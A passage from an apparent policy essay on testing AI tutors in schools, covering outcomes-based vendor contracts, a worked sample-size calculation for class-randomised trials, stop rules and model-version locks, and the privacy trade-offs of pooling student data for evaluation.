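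The study can't show that the contracts caused these gains, because each district also got about $80,000 worth of coaching. The center is now trying versions that cost less than $10,000. K-12 Dive reported that total spending was similar to that under ordinary contracts, although some vendors lost money. *Exploring the Potentials of Outcomes-Based Contracting* (Lu, Groom-Thomas and Loeb, 2025) draws on interviews with district leaders and tutoring companies. One leader said that learning to write a rate card was "like rockets". Several companies worried about the financial risk, which is hardest on small firms. If these contracts spread, they may favour the large vendors that districts already find difficult to bargain with.

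These contracts take usage into account. The center reports that 69% of students in its 2025 software group reached the recommended dosage, against about 5% nationally, but the comparison involves different products and schools. A minimum dosage is a sensible condition, but meeting it should mainly be the district's responsibility. In the study of 181,000 students on a maths platform, teachers, schools and districts accounted for 57% of the variation in use, according to the National Student Support Accelerator. If the district fails to provide the time, it should pay the vendor anyway. If students use the tutor as planned and learn no more than similar students without it, the vendor should lose the part of its fee that depends on results.

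### How large a fair test has to be

Under these rules, the vendor's pay and the decision to expand both depend on a trustworthy test. Suppose a district wants to find out whether an AI tutor changes exam scores by 0.19 standard deviations, the size of the loss in the Turkish trial. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about three points.

1. The district decides how often the study may be wrong. By convention, if the tutor has no effect, the study should report one no more than 5% of the time, counting false gains and false losses together. If the true effect is 0.19, the study should detect it 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power.
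2. Chance alone makes the averages of two groups differ a little, and the standard error measures how much. Under the 5% rule, a difference counts only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all.
3. With n students in each group, the standard error is √(2/n) standard deviations. Setting 0.19 = 2.80 × √(2/n) gives n = 2 × (2.80 / 0.19)², or about 435 students per group.
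4. This assumes that the district assigns students one by one. Teachers usually use a tutor with a whole class, and classmates share answers, so it is better to assign whole classes at random. But students in a class share a teacher and tend to score alike, so 25 classmates provide less information than 25 unrelated students. The intra-class correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes, might be 0.15. For classes of 25, the district must then multiply the group size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6.
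5. That gives about 2,000 students, or 80 classes, per group. The whole study needs 160 classes.

A school with eight classes in a grade would need 19 others like it to reliably detect a loss as large as the Turkish one. If it tested four classes against four alone, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, over four times the Turkish loss. Such a test would usually find "no significant difference" even if the tutor were harmful, and the school might take that as proof of safety.

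Using earlier test scores reduces the number of classes the study needs. If last year's scores account for half the variation in this year's, both within and between classes, 40 classes per group are enough. Detecting smaller effects takes more classes, and an effect of 0.10, the median for school programmes, requires about 290 per group without earlier scores. New York could run the basic version for all five of its high school tools. It would need 80 pilot classes for each tool, or 10,000 students in total, which is a fifth of its cap, plus comparison classes.

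The test should contain new problems, and students should take it without the tutor some weeks after the lessons end. State exams can serve as a later check. In WestEd's *An Evaluation of the Air Tutors Program* (2026), a one-year follow-up, students who had received maths tutoring scored 0.035 standard deviations below a matched comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Before the trial, the district announces a stop rule. It will withdraw the tutor if the result is clearly below zero, expand it only if the result is clearly above zero, and otherwise keep it at its current size while the vendor improves it. Even with 160 classes, the margin of error is about 0.13, so an unclear result can't rule out a small loss. Los Angeles introduced Ed in stages without such a rule. According to Education Week, it piloted Ed with about 1,000 students, then offered it to 55,000 more.

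Vendors will probably dislike this rule because many products would not meet it. When the federal Institute of Education Sciences tested ten reading and maths programs with two successive groups of students, only one had a clearly positive effect.

Model updates are harder to handle because a vendor may replace its model several times a year, while a fair test takes at least a term. The district could require the vendor to keep one version for the school year, except for safety fixes, and to repeat the test before switching to a new model. Students would then sometimes use an older tutor than their friends use at home. For minor updates, the district would have to settle for reading a new sample of conversations.

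### Checking results without another inBloom

Most schools can't run this test alone, so they have to pool their results. Researchers would want to know which students had the tutor, how much they used it, and how they scored before and afterwards. The tutor company usually holds the usage data, and the school holds the scores. Putting both in one database for dozens of districts would recreate much of what parents opposed in inBloom. Data minimisation makes it harder to check whether a tutor works, so districts that want to check have a reason to collect and link more data.

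The conflict already slows research. *What a Year of Generative AI in Real Classrooms Is Teaching Us* (Bronson, 2026) describes ten projects that are trying AI tools in schools, nine of them with comparison groups. Their hardest obstacles were data-sharing agreements, lengthy ethics reviews and partner cooperation.

The easiest solution is to share less data. If whole classes are assigned at random, the basic test needs only each class's average score before and after, its size and whether it had the tutor. Twenty schools could send 160 rows of numbers to a university without any student names. But nobody could then see which children the tutor helped or harmed. Averages for smaller groups would help, but a class of 25 may have only two or three English learners, and their average would reveal a lot about each of them. Every school would also have to prepare its figures in the same way, and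 outsiders could not easily spot mistakes.

Researchers with questions about particular groups can run their code where the records are stored, without ever seeing the records. SafeInsights, a project based at Rice University with $90 million from the National Science Foundation, works this way. *This $90M Education Research Project Is Banking on Data Privacy* (Tamez-Robledo, 2024) describes it as an attempt to use the data on learning platforms without exposing students to outsiders. This approach is expensive, and published results can still identify people if the groups are small. *PPTs as potential solutions to education data privacy concerns*, from Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, treats protecting published results as a separate task from protecting the records during analysis.

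SafeInsights also lets the organisations that hold the data, some of which are educational technology companies, approve studies and vet the results. A vendor could therefore refuse a study that might embarrass it. The district's contract should require the vendor to accept any study the district approves.

A third option is a research centre that holds linked records under strict rules. Federation of American Scientists' *Privacy-Preserving Research Models Essential for Large Scale Education R&D Infrastructure* cites the North Carolina Education Research Data Center as an example. Such a centre can answer more questions than the other two options, but one break-in could expose every student whose records it holds. A centre for studying AI tutors could reduce the risk by telling families in advance, admitting no vendors, and storing only the fields that a published study needs. It could also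 destroy the link between names and scores on a fixed date. An early date would protect students better, but it could prevent the centre from detecting slow losses like the entrance-exam losses in China, which took about two years to build up.
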